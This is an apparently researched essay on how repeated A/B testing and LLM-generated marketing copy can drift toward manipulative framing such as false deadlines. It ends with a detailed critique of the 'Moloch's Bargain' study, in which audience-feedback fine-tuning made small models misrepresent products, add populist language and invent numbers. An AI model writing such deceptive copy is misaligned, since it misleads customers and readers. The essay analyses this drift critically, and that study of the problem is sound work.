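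The two meta-analyses also disagree about whether scarcity has a larger effect when it comes from high demand or from restricted supply. Ladeira and colleagues found an effect of 0.55 for high demand and 0.19 for restricted supply, while Barton and colleagues found a slightly larger effect for supply. Because the two analyses draw on much of the same literature, their agreement about the overall effect isn't independent confirmation, and their disagreement about the details suggests that the details depend on how researchers sort the studies. Both found wide variation between studies, and Ladeira and colleagues even estimated negative effects for some categories, including products with no season (−0.22, from 22 results). Scarcity therefore increases sales on average, but that average is a poor guide to any single product.

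### Negative and frightening headlines

Upworthy, the news site whose headline tests Ye and colleagues used to train their predictor, is probably the best-documented case of a publisher learning a style from its own experiments. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising ones on visitors. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) credit this kind of testing at Upworthy and its contemporaries with identifying the style now called clickbait. The style attracted so many readers that Facebook announced changes to its recommendation algorithms in November 2016 to curb it. Human editors wrote those headlines, so choosing copy by its test results could change how it was written well before language models supplied the variants.

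Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, asked what the winning headlines had in common. They analysed 12,448 tests containing about 53,700 headlines, which had received 2.8 million clicks from 205 million views. They used a standard sentiment dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. Every test compared headlines for the same story, so differences in clicks within a test could not be due to one story being gloomier than another.

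For a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% in relative terms, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per 10,000 views. The effect is tiny for any one headline, but Robertson and colleagues estimated it precisely, and it held up when they repeated the analysis with other dictionaries. On the common scale they used to compare influences, the effect of headline length was over two and a half times as large as that of negative words.

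Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not individual words. An editor who replaced a cheerful headline with a bleak one probably also changed what it promised, its rhythm and how much it gave away, and the analysis adjusted for only a few such differences. The dictionary is also crude, and counted "kind" as a positive word in a headline that called a question "actually kind of important".

The more serious problem for the premise is that negative wording is not the same as manipulation. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%. Its rival, which told readers that if they supported the troops, they should sacrifice at least 12 minutes for them, had a click rate of 0.21%. The dictionary scored the second headline as positive because it contains "support", but it is plainly the guilt trip of the pair. One test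 can't establish how readers respond to guilt, but this one shows that a count of negative words can classify emotional pressure as positive.

Before seeing the main data, Robertson and colleagues predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would each attract clicks and that words of joy would put readers off. The predictions held for sadness and joy, but anger made no detectable difference, and fear words slightly lowered the click rate. The fear result counts against the assumption that a click-maximising system will drift towards scaring people, at least for headlines.

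Clicks are only one possible objective. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* extends the finding about negativity to sharing, although it doesn't draw on message tests. Fear may also do better when the message asks for more than a click.

The main evidence on how people respond to different framings comes from health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 articles on fear appeals, which are messages that emphasise the harm people will suffer if they ignore the advice. Across more than 27,000 participants, these messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, and better for one-off actions than for habits. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

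This is compatible with the Upworthy result. A fear appeal describes a danger to the reader and a way to avoid it, whereas a headline with a frightening word may only suggest that the article will be unpleasant to read. If that explains the difference, sales copy is more like a health campaign, because it presents the product as the way to avoid the danger. An alarm company's email saying that burglars are targeting your street has this structure.

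Most fear appeals in the health literature warn about real risks, though, so the average of 0.29 is weaker evidence about fear that doesn't fit the product. Walkers in the study by Hofer and colleagues rated loss-framed messages least helpful, which is a small piece of evidence against such messages, although helpfulness ratings don't measure how many steps people took.

### Political fundraising emails

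Many people have seen this kind of copy in political emails, which use final notices, midnight deadlines and messages of disappointment from candidates. *Manipulative Tactics Are the Norm in Political Emails* (2023), by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, covers more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations, collected during the 2020 US election cycle. The median active sender used deceptive formatting in about 5% of its emails, such as a sender line that made the email look like part of an ongoing conversation. In about 37% of its emails, it used sensational subject lines or similar tactics to press people to open them.

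Campaigns' continued use of these tactics suggests that they work but doesn't prove it. Mathur and colleagues signed up from different parts of the country and found senders refining the tactics with A/B tests, which is some further evidence that they work. But the researchers could see only what campaigns sent, not who opened the emails or gave money. A tactic can also become common because a few consultants write for many candidates, because campaigns copy one another, or because an alarming subject line is easy to try.

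A tactic that wins every subject-line test may still only increase opens. A reader who opens an email because it looks like a reply from a colleague may close it on seeing a donation form. Prevalence also hides a competitive effect. If every other email in an inbox is sensational, a campaign may lose by writing plainly, although every campaign would raise as much if they all toned down their emails. The frequency of these emails therefore can't settle the question. Better evidence would come from comparing campaigns that test heavily with similar ones that don't, to see whether the first group becomes more manipulative as the election approaches.

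### Flu-shot reminders

The best counter-evidence comes from researchers who weren't selling anything. In the autumn of 2020, Katherine Milkman, a behavioural scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues ran a "megastudy", a large experiment that tests many ideas at once on the same population. According to *A guide to megastudies*, they invited proposals from about 100 behavioural scientists, received more than 30 designs, and chose nine, which produced 22 text messages. Nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients received either one of these messages or none. The researchers then counted how many got a flu shot over about three months.

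All 22 messages raised the flu vaccination rate compared with sending no message, by an average of 2.0 percentage points. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that the most effective ones told patients a flu shot was "waiting" for them and reminded them more than once. Milkman and colleagues reported that neither experts nor lay people had predicted which message would work best.

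The same research group ran a companion study with two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger. *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders* reports that patients with an upcoming routine appointment received either one of 19 kinds of message or none. The most effective approach was to remind patients twice and tell them that a flu shot was reserved for them. Messages also did better when they resembled what patients would expect from their doctor, and worse when they were surprising or chatty.

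Neither winning message threatens anyone or sets a deadline, but both involve some artifice. "Waiting for you" is true if the pharmacy has doses in the fridge, though some patients may picture one with their name on it. "Reserved for you" means that a dose has been set aside for the patient, which is false if the clinic hasn't done so. The wording seems to work partly because people dislike giving up what they think is theirs. A strict reader could call that a small deception. I think it is much milder than the false midnight deadline, because a patient who acts on it gets what the message promised.

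This is weaker evidence against the premise if the plain reminder wasn't tested against manipulative messages. Scientists and health systems choosing messages for a vaccination campaign are unlikely to have included a false deadline or an invented shortage, so the megastudies show only that a plain reminder beat other respectable messages.

The audience also matters. *Know Thy Patient, Know Thy Nudge* points out that the Walmart patients had already agreed to receive messages, whereas a similar Danish trial sent its messages by default. In the Danish trial, people with cardiovascular disease, who have more reason to want the vaccine, responded more strongly than others. A reminder helps people who already intend to get a flu shot because their obstacle is mostly remembering, but it doesn't give someone who has no wish for new running shoes a reason to buy them.

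Commerce also has willing audiences, including shoppers with items in their basket and customers whose subscriptions are about to expire. Plain offers can also outperform pressure tactics because they are worth more to the customer. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices*, a study of tests across many firms, finds that price promotions work best early in a customer's visit and shipping promotions work best near the checkout. A bandit algorithm choosing between free shipping and a countdown timer at the checkout might well settle on free shipping. The shop may not benefit from that choice unless the algorithm's objective accounts for the cost of shipping.

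### When the claim is false

The evidence that framing increases response is strongest for scarcity and deadlines in shops, where laboratory and field results agree, though the gains are probably a few per cent at most and may disappear for some products. Fear words in news headlines do not increase response. The evidence on political email is inconclusive. All of this evidence concerns how messages were framed, not whether their claims were true.

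That hardly matters for an immediate objective such as clicks or sales. Readers cannot check a deadline when they first see it, so a test of honest deadlines also predicts how dishonest ones will do at first. Even if a false deadline sells no more than a true one, it has the advantage of always being available. A shop that holds four sales a year can truthfully say "ends tonight" on four days, and on the other 361 a generator can get the extra 1.5% only by making something up.

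Readers might stop responding to a framing once they recognise it. Upworthy's click rates fell steeply over the life of the site, and Robertson and colleagues think its headlines worked best while the style was new. The same could happen to a shop that tells customers every night that its sale ends tonight, but the decline might take months, and the test that chose the email would have ended long before. Measuring it would require sending identical deadlines to two groups of customers, honouring the deadline for one group, quietly extending the offer for the other, and following both for a year. University researchers would have trouble getting permission to deceive customers like that. Plenty of companies already have the data for a rough version of the comparison, but they have little reason to publish it.

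## How repeated selection raises the share of manipulative messages

A few per cent more sales is a small advantage for one email. It matters more when a system copies its best-selling emails every round, because each round starts with the pool left by the previous one. The formula biologists use for this kind of process in animals works equally well for emails.

### The Price equation

George Price, working in London around 1970, derived an equation for how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The trait here is whether an email contains a false deadline, and an email's success is the number of copies it gets in the next round. The change in the average equals the covariance between trait and success, divided by average success, plus a term for changes made during rewriting:

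$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is 1 for an email with a false deadline and 0 for any other, w is success, and Δz is the difference in z between an email and its rewritten copy. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The first term measures selection, and the second measures the generator's own bias.

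Suppose the shop has a pool of 1,000 emails, and 50 of them (5%) contain a false deadline. As before, 2.4% of recipients buy when the email has a false deadline, and 2.0% buy when it doesn't. The shop fills the next round with copies of these emails in proportion to their sales. The covariance between having a false deadline and the sales rate is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.4 percentage points, or 0.019 percentage points, and the average sales rate is 2.02%. Dividing the covariance by the average gives an increase of 0.0094, so selection raises the share of emails with false deadlines from 5% to about 5.9%.

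Suppose the generator also rewords every copy and tends to add a false deadline to 2% of the plain ones. That raises the share of messages with false deadlines by another 1.9 points, twice as much as selection did. While false deadlines are rare, even this small tendency raises their share more than customers' responses do, because selection has few such messages to copy. Once half the pool has false deadlines, selection adds 4.5 points per round and rewording adds only 0.9.

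A generator can also counteract selection by removing false deadlines from some emails. If it removes them from one in ten of the emails that have them, the share of emails with false deadlines stops rising at 40%. If it removes them from more than one in six, false deadlines eventually disappear, even though emails with them sell better.

If there is no covariance and rewriting is unbiased, both terms are zero and the average does not change. In a small pool, chance will produce some covariance, but it is as likely to lower the share of manipulative messages as to raise it.

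False deadlines can covary with an email's success without contributing to it. If the generator tends to put them in emails that also offer free shipping, and customers are responding to the shipping, the false deadlines will still spread. A shop could therefore end up with a lot of manipulative copy that doesn't increase its sales.

### Growth round by round

When copies are proportional to sales, the odds of a false deadline (emails with one divided by emails without) multiply by 2.4/2.0 = 1.2 each round. A 5% share means odds of 1 to 19, so without any bias in rewriting

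$$\text{odds after } t \text{ rounds} = \frac{1.2^{\,t}}{19}$$

The share of manipulative messages reaches 18% after 8 rounds, about half after 16, 81% after 24 and about 95% after 32. The early rounds look harmless because someone who read ten random emails from the pool in the first week would probably find at most one false deadline.

Because the generator introduces false deadlines at a rate of 2%, messages with false deadlines make up half the pool after about 10 rounds instead of 16. Even a pool that started with none would be more than half such messages by the 13th round.

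A gain of 20% is far larger than most real ones, though. Using the average gains that Qubit reported for low-stock messages (2.9%) and time limits (1.5%) makes selection much slower:

| Gain in sales | Rounds from 5% to 50% | With weekly rounds | With hourly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | just under 4 months | 16 hours |
| 2.9% | 103 | 2 years | 4 days |
| 1.5% | 198 | almost 4 years | 8 days |

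Going from 50% to 95% takes the same amount of time again. A newsletter that tests one batch a week at realistic gains will probably have changed its products, staff and software before selection alone fills it with deadlines. A system that tests a batch every hour reaches that point within weeks. Email is too slow for hourly rounds because many people don't open a message within the hour, but notices on a website could be tested that often.

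Copying emails in proportion to sales also changes the mix more slowly than other rules do. After a single even split, Thompson sampling put the false deadline in 97% of the shop's next emails, and an A/B tester who drops the loser switches everyone to the winner at once. Those rules choose between two fixed texts. The slower calculation better describes how a framing spreads through a whole pool of emails as the shop models emails for new products on old ones.

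### Picking the best of many

A language model makes it easy to test a hundred variants instead of two, which strengthens selection within a single round. Suppose manipulativeness and measured response are both normally distributed across variants, with a correlation of 0.3. On average, the winner is then more manipulative than the average variant by 0.3 times the expected highest value among draws from a standard normal distribution, with one draw per variant. This difference is 0.17 standard deviations for 2 variants, 0.75 for 100, and 0.97 for 1,000.

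The correlation of 0.3 is a plausible assumption. If half the variants carried a low-stock message that raised sales by 2.9%, and the standard deviation of the variants' true sales rates were 5% of the average, the correlation between the message and those true rates would be about 0.29.

Measurement is never perfect, however. A variant can lead because it is good or because it was lucky, and luck has nothing to do with manipulativeness. If ρ is the correlation with the true response rate and eₙ is the expected top score among n draws, then

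$$\text{winner's average} = \rho\, e_n \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_N^2}}$$

where σ_T is the spread of true rates and σ_N is the spread due to luck. The shop has a fixed number of customers, so every variant it adds leaves fewer recipients for each and makes luck more important. The last column of this table assumes that 100,000 recipients are available, that average sales are 2% and that true rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

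| Variants tested | Winner's manipulativeness, no luck involved | Same, with 100,000 recipients to share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | under 0.1 |

If a shop has limited traffic, testing a thousand variants selects less strongly for manipulation than testing two, because the shop would mostly be choosing the email that did best by chance. The danger from easily generated variants is greatest on platforms with enough recipients to measure them all.

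### How much traffic selection needs

The number of available recipients limits how quickly selection can be repeated. Detecting the difference between 2.0% and 2.4% with 80% power takes about 21,000 recipients per variant, by the sample-size formula used for Qubit's gains. One reliable comparison of two variants therefore takes about 42,000 people. Repeating it every hour would take about a million a day, and a single round with 100 variants would take about 2.1 million.

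This limits careful testers more than careless ones. If the shop switched to whichever email was ahead after sending each to 1,000 recipients, it would pick the false deadline about seven times in ten. It could make 21 such decisions with the 42,000 recipients used in one careful test, and about 15 would favour the false deadline. The pool would therefore still shift towards manipulative messages, even though each decision is unreliable.

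A commercial system called Ascend has used a similar approach to design web pages. It keeps a population of candidate pages, shows them to live visitors, and breeds new candidates from the ones that get the most sign-ups or purchases. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) describes how it tests many designs in parallel, whereas human designers usually change one thing at a time. According to *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020), Ascend typically needs about 2,000 visitors per candidate, a few dozen candidates, and 10 to 20 generations to beat the existing page. With 30 candidates and 15 generations, that comes to 900,000 visitors. *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2018) describes making better use of the traffic by using a bandit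 algorithm to send more visitors to the candidates that most needed them.

In one case Ascend came up with similar brash sign-up boxes so often that the designers nicknamed it "the ugly widget generator". The ugly box did 45% better than the original. Nothing about an ugly box is deceptive, but it is a clear example of selection arriving at something that the people in charge disliked and would not have made themselves. (The gains come from people connected with the product, who claim improvements of 10–200%, so they deserve some suspicion.)

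In Ascend, a human expert listed the permitted headings, colours, images and layouts in advance, along with any forbidden combinations. Evolution could only recombine these elements, so a false deadline could win only if somebody had put it on the list. A language model that writes freely is not restricted to a list of approved elements.

### Simulated audiences

When a shortage of people limits testing, one option is to simulate them. Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT A/B*, built a system in which language models play the customers. They first interviewed six practitioners at e-commerce companies, who said that a feature usually took between three months and more than a year to go from idea to decision, and that teams competed for user traffic.

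The system works in these steps:

1. A language model invents customers with an age, income, job and shopping habits.
2. The system gives each one a task, such as finding a smart speaker under $40 with strong reviews, and assigns it to one of two versions of a website.
3. A script reduces each web page to a structured list of products, prices, ratings and filters.
4. The model picks an action: search, open a product, apply a filter, buy or stop. A browser carries it out on the live site, and the model gets the next page. Each session can last up to 20 actions.
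5. The system compares purchases and other behaviour between the two versions.

Lu and colleagues ran a simulated A/B test on Amazon's website with 1,000 shoppers played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Half saw the normal panel of search filters and half saw a shorter one. Amazon ran the same comparison on 2 million real customers at the same time. The simulation cost about $2,925.

The simulated shoppers bought slightly more with the shorter panel, and Lu and colleagues report that this difference was statistically significant and in the same direction as the human result. The significance claim looks wrong. Their table gives 403 purchasers out of 500 with the normal panel and 414 out of 500 with the shorter one. A standard test on those counts gives a χ² of about 0.8, below both the 3.84 required for significance and the 5.51 they report. The paper also omits the human results for the shorter panel,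 so readers can't check how closely the two experiments agreed. Two experiments that each find either an increase or a decrease would agree on the direction half the time by chance.

On the normal panel, which does have figures for both groups, the simulated shoppers behaved quite differently from people. They averaged 1.4 searches per session against 6.4 for people, opened 1.9 products against 7.0, and made 0.81 purchases against 0.62. Simulated shoppers that usually buy after opening about two products are a poor substitute for customers who hesitate, and those are the customers false urgency works on.

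Full shopping sessions are too expensive for large tests. At the same cost per session, 42,000 simulated shoppers would cost about $123,000. Those sessions each used 875,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while reading an email and deciding whether to buy might take a thousand. At the same price per token, testing both of the shop's emails on 42,000 simulated readers would cost about $140. The shop could then run a round every hour without sending any emails.

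The loop would select for whatever the model responds to when it plays a customer. Adding simulated readers reduces the effect of luck but doesn't change how the model tends to respond, so using 42,000 of them measures those tendencies very precisely. If the model reacts to "ends tonight" more strongly than people do, the pool will fill with deadlines that real customers' responses never favoured. If it reacts less strongly, the loop will favour plainer copy. The results also depend on how a system prepares the page. The script in step 3 strips out banners and advertisements, so a shopper in that system might never encounter a countdown timer at the top of the page.

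Simulated readers also don't come back the next morning and find that the price hasn't changed. They can't feel cheated or unsubscribe unless somebody builds that into the simulation. Lu and colleagues present their system as a way to screen designs before a human test, not to replace one. The human test can then catch the simulation's mistakes, but only among the variants that the simulation let through.

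### False winners

When few ideas work, many of the winners are not real. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate how often a statistically significant improvement has no real effect behind it:

$$P(\text{no effect} \mid \text{significant}) = \frac{0.025\,\pi}{0.025\,\pi + \text{power} \times (1-\pi)}$$

where π is the share of tested ideas that do nothing. The 0.025 is half of the usual 0.05 threshold, because only improvements count as wins. At companies such as Booking.com and Netflix, where about 10% of ideas succeed, 22% of winners would be false even in tests with 80% power. With 20% power the figure is 53%. If the shop has the same success rate, keeps testing on 10,000 recipients per variant, and its good ideas raise sales by 2.9%, the formula puts the figure above 80%.

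Luck also exaggerates the results of real winners. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the mistake of choosing the wrong variant from the mistake of overestimating the chosen one. The shop can overestimate a variant even when it hasn't chosen wrongly. If it sends 100 variants to 10,000 people each, and all of them have a true sales rate of 2.0%, no choice can be wrong. Yet the top variant's measured rate will be about 2.35% on average, almost as high as the false deadline's rate in the original test.

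False winners make the pool more random, which on its own weakens selection for manipulative copy. If the pool has equal numbers of plain and urgent emails, a plain one is as likely to win by luck as an urgent one. But false winners can lead to more manipulative copy when somebody draws a lesson from the result. A shop that believes deadlines raise sales by 20%, when the true figure is 1.5%, will ask for more of them and expect to lose a lot of sales if it gives them up.

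One way to correct the exaggeration is cross-fitting, which uses part of the data to choose the winner and the rest to estimate how well it performs. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) instead corrects inflated estimates using prior expectations based on data, because repeating every experiment on a large scale would cost too much. But Berman and colleagues find that choosing the variant with the highest observed result works well for a manager who only wants to pick the best one. A shop that cares only about sales therefore has little reason to measure how much its false deadlines add to them.

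Real testing programmes improve slowly for the same reasons. Kohavi and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results over a year and a half raised conversion by 6% in total, and that the average successful experiment added 0.3%.

### Messages that wear off

The calculations so far assume that an email sells at the same rate however often people see it. Duolingo, the language-learning app, found that this assumption did not hold for its daily practice reminders. In *Hi, it's Duo*, the company says most of its users have "probably felt a bit guilty" when swiping one away.

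Duolingo's staff write the reminders in advance, and the app used to pick one at random. Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles replaced the random choice with a bandit algorithm, whose reward was a learner completing a lesson. Duolingo first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days and found two problems.

Some reminders suit only certain learners, such as those with a streak (several days of practice in a row). Many of these learners would have practised anyway, so counting completed lessons would make a streak reminder look more effective than it is. Duolingo therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

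Duolingo's reminders worked better when the learner had not seen them recently. An ordinary bandit algorithm finds the best message and repeats it, which makes it less effective. Duolingo's version lowers the score of any reminder the learner has seen recently and lets the score recover over time, following the same forgetting curve the app uses to schedule vocabulary practice. Yancey and Settles (2020) report in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* that the system raised daily active users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2% over a strong baseline.

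Meta explains in *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) that repetitive Instagram notifications can feel like spam and lead people to turn notifications off. The company now lowers the ranking of notifications that are too similar to one another, and says this cut the number sent each day while raising the click rate.

Messages lose their effect as readers get used to them, which stops any one text from taking over but may not stop a framing from doing so. If "ends at midnight" wears off, the system can rotate through "last few hours", "final call" and "closing tonight", and each will be new to the reader. The advantage disappears only when people tire of deadlines in general. The shop also needs a steady supply of new messages, so more of its copy comes straight from the generator and reflects the generator's tendencies.

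Novelty can also make an email look better in a short test than it is. An email that wins in its first week partly because it is novel will do worse in its fifth. Selection then keeps replacing last month's winners with new emails, and a new email that makes a more alarming claim than any before it has an advantage while the surprise lasts.

### How results get back into the copy

Duolingo's bandit algorithm chose from a fixed pool of reminders, sending some more often and others less. This is the only way of using test results in which no author writes or revises messages in response to them. Such a system can make a manipulative message common only if that message is already in the pool, and an operator can learn everything the system might send by reading the pool once.

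Duolingo also said that it could use what the bandit had learned to design better notifications. Someone has to write those new messages, and in an automated loop the author is often a language model with last month's results in its prompt. If the model copies the winning message's deadline into every new draft, a framing that would have needed 16 rounds to reach half the pool can dominate after one. The model may also write a more extreme, untested version, such as changing "ends at midnight" to "ends in one hour".

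Emails that win a test by luck do the most damage when a model uses past results to write new ones. A bandit algorithm will send a lucky email too often for a while, then correct itself as more results come in. But a model given that email's results may write ten more like it, and each has to be tested on its own recipients before anyone finds out that the idea doesn't work.

Putting results in the prompt also changes the question of intent. Unlike the shop's original bandit, a model given both emails and their sales figures has the false deadline in its input, and may cite it as the reason for its next draft. But unless the prompt also includes the shop's pricing plans, the model has no way to determine that the deadline is false.

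Companies can also train the model on the winners, which adjusts its parameters to make similar text more likely. This affects every later draft, including drafts for products the shop has never tested. To undo it, the shop would have to retrain the model or return to an older version, whereas old results in a prompt can be quickly deleted. If a marketing vendor trains one model on the winning emails of all its clients, a new client could get false deadlines in its first campaign, before any of its own customers had responded to one.

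## Experiments in which audience feedback made AI-written copy less honest

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open language models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, then trained each model on whichever of its texts a simulated audience preferred. The trained models mostly won over more of the audience, but in most cases they also wrote more text that was false or populist, or that encouraged dangerous behavior. El and Zou conclude that competing for an audience makes models less honest.

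Their abstract reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In absolute terms, that is about three more pitches in every thousand.

### Training two models on what an audience preferred

The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. The sales experiment worked like this:

1. The model reads the Amazon description of an electronics product and writes two one-paragraph pitches, setting out its reasoning before each. The prompt asks it to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".
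2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 customers. Each reads both pitches, writes down some thoughts and chooses one to buy.
3. The pitch that most customers chose goes into the training set, along with the reasoning that led to it. The other pitch is thrown away.
4. After 1,024 products, training makes the model more likely to write text like the winners.
5. The trained model writes pitches for 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checks them for misrepresentation.

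This method is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried a second method, text feedback, which trains the model to predict the customers' thoughts as well, since these might show which parts of a pitch worked. If a is the product description, m₁ and m₂ are the two pitches, m_y is the winner and tᵢ is what customer i thought, the two training losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RFT}} = -\operatorname{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right], \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{TFB}} = \mathcal L_{\text{RFT}} - \operatorname{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\right]$$

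where π_θ is the probability that the model gives to a text.

Each customer had a short biography. El and Zou print two of them, one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and one for the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. The customers saw the pitches but not the product description, so, like the readers of the shop's midnight deadline, they had no way to tell that a claim was false.

The three middle columns of the table below show the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged. The last column shows the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%, first for rejection fine-tuning and then for text feedback.

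| Model and problem | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misrepresentation in pitches | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 | 6.3 / 5.9 |
| Qwen, misrepresentation in pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 0.1 / 0.5 |
| Llama, invented numbers in campaign statements | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 | 4.2 / 4.9 |
| Qwen, invented numbers in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
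| Llama, populist language in campaign statements | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 | 4.2 / 4.9 |
| Qwen, populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
| Llama, invented numbers in posts | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 | 2.8 / 2.4 |
| Qwen, invented numbers in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 5.4 / 7.5 |
| Llama, unsafe encouragement in posts | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 2.8 / 2.4 |
| Qwen, unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 5.4 / 7.5 |

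El and Zou call the invented numbers "disinformation", but their check only detects figures in a text that are missing from its source. In one example, a post about a bombing in Quetta gives the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. In an example from the sales task, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case doesn't mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentions "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, it describes the case as silicone, which the product description never mentions.

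The values in nine of the ten rows rose under both methods. In the exception, Llama's posts became more popular while the share with invented numbers fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

### How firm the increases are

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama gained 6.3 points and misrepresentation rose 5.7%. With text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and misrepresentation rose 14.0%. The abstract's election figures even combine two models. The 4.9-point gain is Llama's, while the increases of 22.3% and 12.5% are from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all describe the same trained model.

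A bigger problem is the small number of pitches involved. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60% with training, which is an increase from about 23 to about 27 pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set three times because its verdicts vary. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's, so the whole increase comes from one of the three checks. For Qwen, the number of misrepresentations rose from about 9 to about 15.

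If each pitch is an independent draw, the standard error of the difference is about 7 pitches for Llama and 5 for Qwen, so chance could easily explain either increase. The standard deviations that El and Zou report don't rule this out, because they measure only how much GPT-4o's checks of the same pitches varied.

The untrained models' scores also show roughly how much results vary by chance. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. An untrained model has learned nothing from either audience, so its scores in the two experiments should differ only by chance. Untrained Llama's posts contained invented numbers 7.78% of the time in one experiment and 5.86% in the other, a gap almost as large as the fall after training. Its campaign statements were populist 23.0% and 20.9% of the time, a gap larger than the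 rise after training in the first experiment.

Under text feedback, Qwen's posts with invented numbers rose from 17 to 49 out of 1,024, far more than chance would produce. With the second audience, the share also rose, from 2.70% to 4.79%. Misrepresentation and populist language increased in all eight combinations of model, method and audience. These comparisons share baselines, so they aren't independent, but their consistent direction is some evidence of a small real increase. The other problems didn't increase as consistently. With the second audience, the average rate of invented numbers in campaign statements didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

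Qwen's larger sales gain came with the smaller rise in misrepresentation, which suggests that misrepresentation was not what won customers over. With the first audience, rejection fine-tuning improved Qwen's win rate by only 0.08 points, while misrepresentation rose by about half a percentage point. Text feedback improved its win rate by 7.75 points with the second audience, and misrepresentation rose only from 1.17% to 1.24%.

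### Selection or a side effect of training

Training can make a model less honest even if the audience doesn't prefer dishonest pitches. Fine-tuning a model on a thousand of its own pitches might make it less likely to follow instructions, including the instruction to stay true to the description. In the Price equation, this would be a bias in the generator rather than an effect of the audience's choices.

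El and Zou did not train a control copy of each model on pitches picked by coin toss. If such a copy misrepresented products just as often, the cause would be the training itself rather than the audience's feedback. The control would have required only six training runs, for two models on three tasks, and each of their runs took an hour or two on a single graphics processor.

Without the control, a rough calculation shows how much selection could have done. Suppose a flagged text makes up a share p of what the model writes, and beats an unflagged one with probability w. When the audience picks the better of two texts,

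$$\frac{\text{flagged share among winners}}{\text{flagged share before selection}} = p + 2(1-p)\,w \approx 2w$$

as long as flagged texts are rare. If the trained model then reproduces the share in its training set, Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation needs flagged pitches to win 57% of the time, which is plausible. Qwen's 57% rise needs them to win 79% of the time. That is possible, but then it is odd that training on the same winners made Qwen's pitches no more popular.

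Qwen's invented numbers nearly tripled with the first audience. Picking the better of two posts can at most double how often a rare trait appears, even if the trait wins every time, so selection for invented numbers can't be the whole explanation. The audience may have preferred posts with specific figures, true or not, and a model that writes more figures will get more of them wrong. This fits El and Zou's example, in which the post about Quetta had no casualty numbers before training, correct ones after rejection fine-tuning, and a wrong one after text feedback. If so, audience feedback caused the false statements even though nobody in the audience preferred a false figure to a true one.

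The calculation also shows that the added deception can have contributed little to the sales gain. Text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation rate by 0.32 percentage points and its win rate by 5.9 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had won its contest, those pitches would account for less than 0.2 points of the increase in win rate. Llama could therefore have kept nearly all of its gain without the additional misrepresentation, which makes "bargain" a misleading name for the sales result.

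El and Zou also compared the pitches with human readers. They recruited 40 participants online, kept the 38 who passed attention checks, and showed each about 25 pairs of pitches. Both pitches in a pair were for the same product, one from the original Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%. El and Zou note that this is close to the simulated result, although the human figure has a margin of error of at least 3 points either way.

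The p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if the 925 choices were independent. But the choices covered only 49 products, and people who see the same two pitches tend to agree about which is better. A correlation of 0.1 between their judgments would raise the p-value to about 0.02, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The preference is therefore probably real, but it isn't evidence that people like being misled, because at a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches from the trained model would have misrepresented the product.

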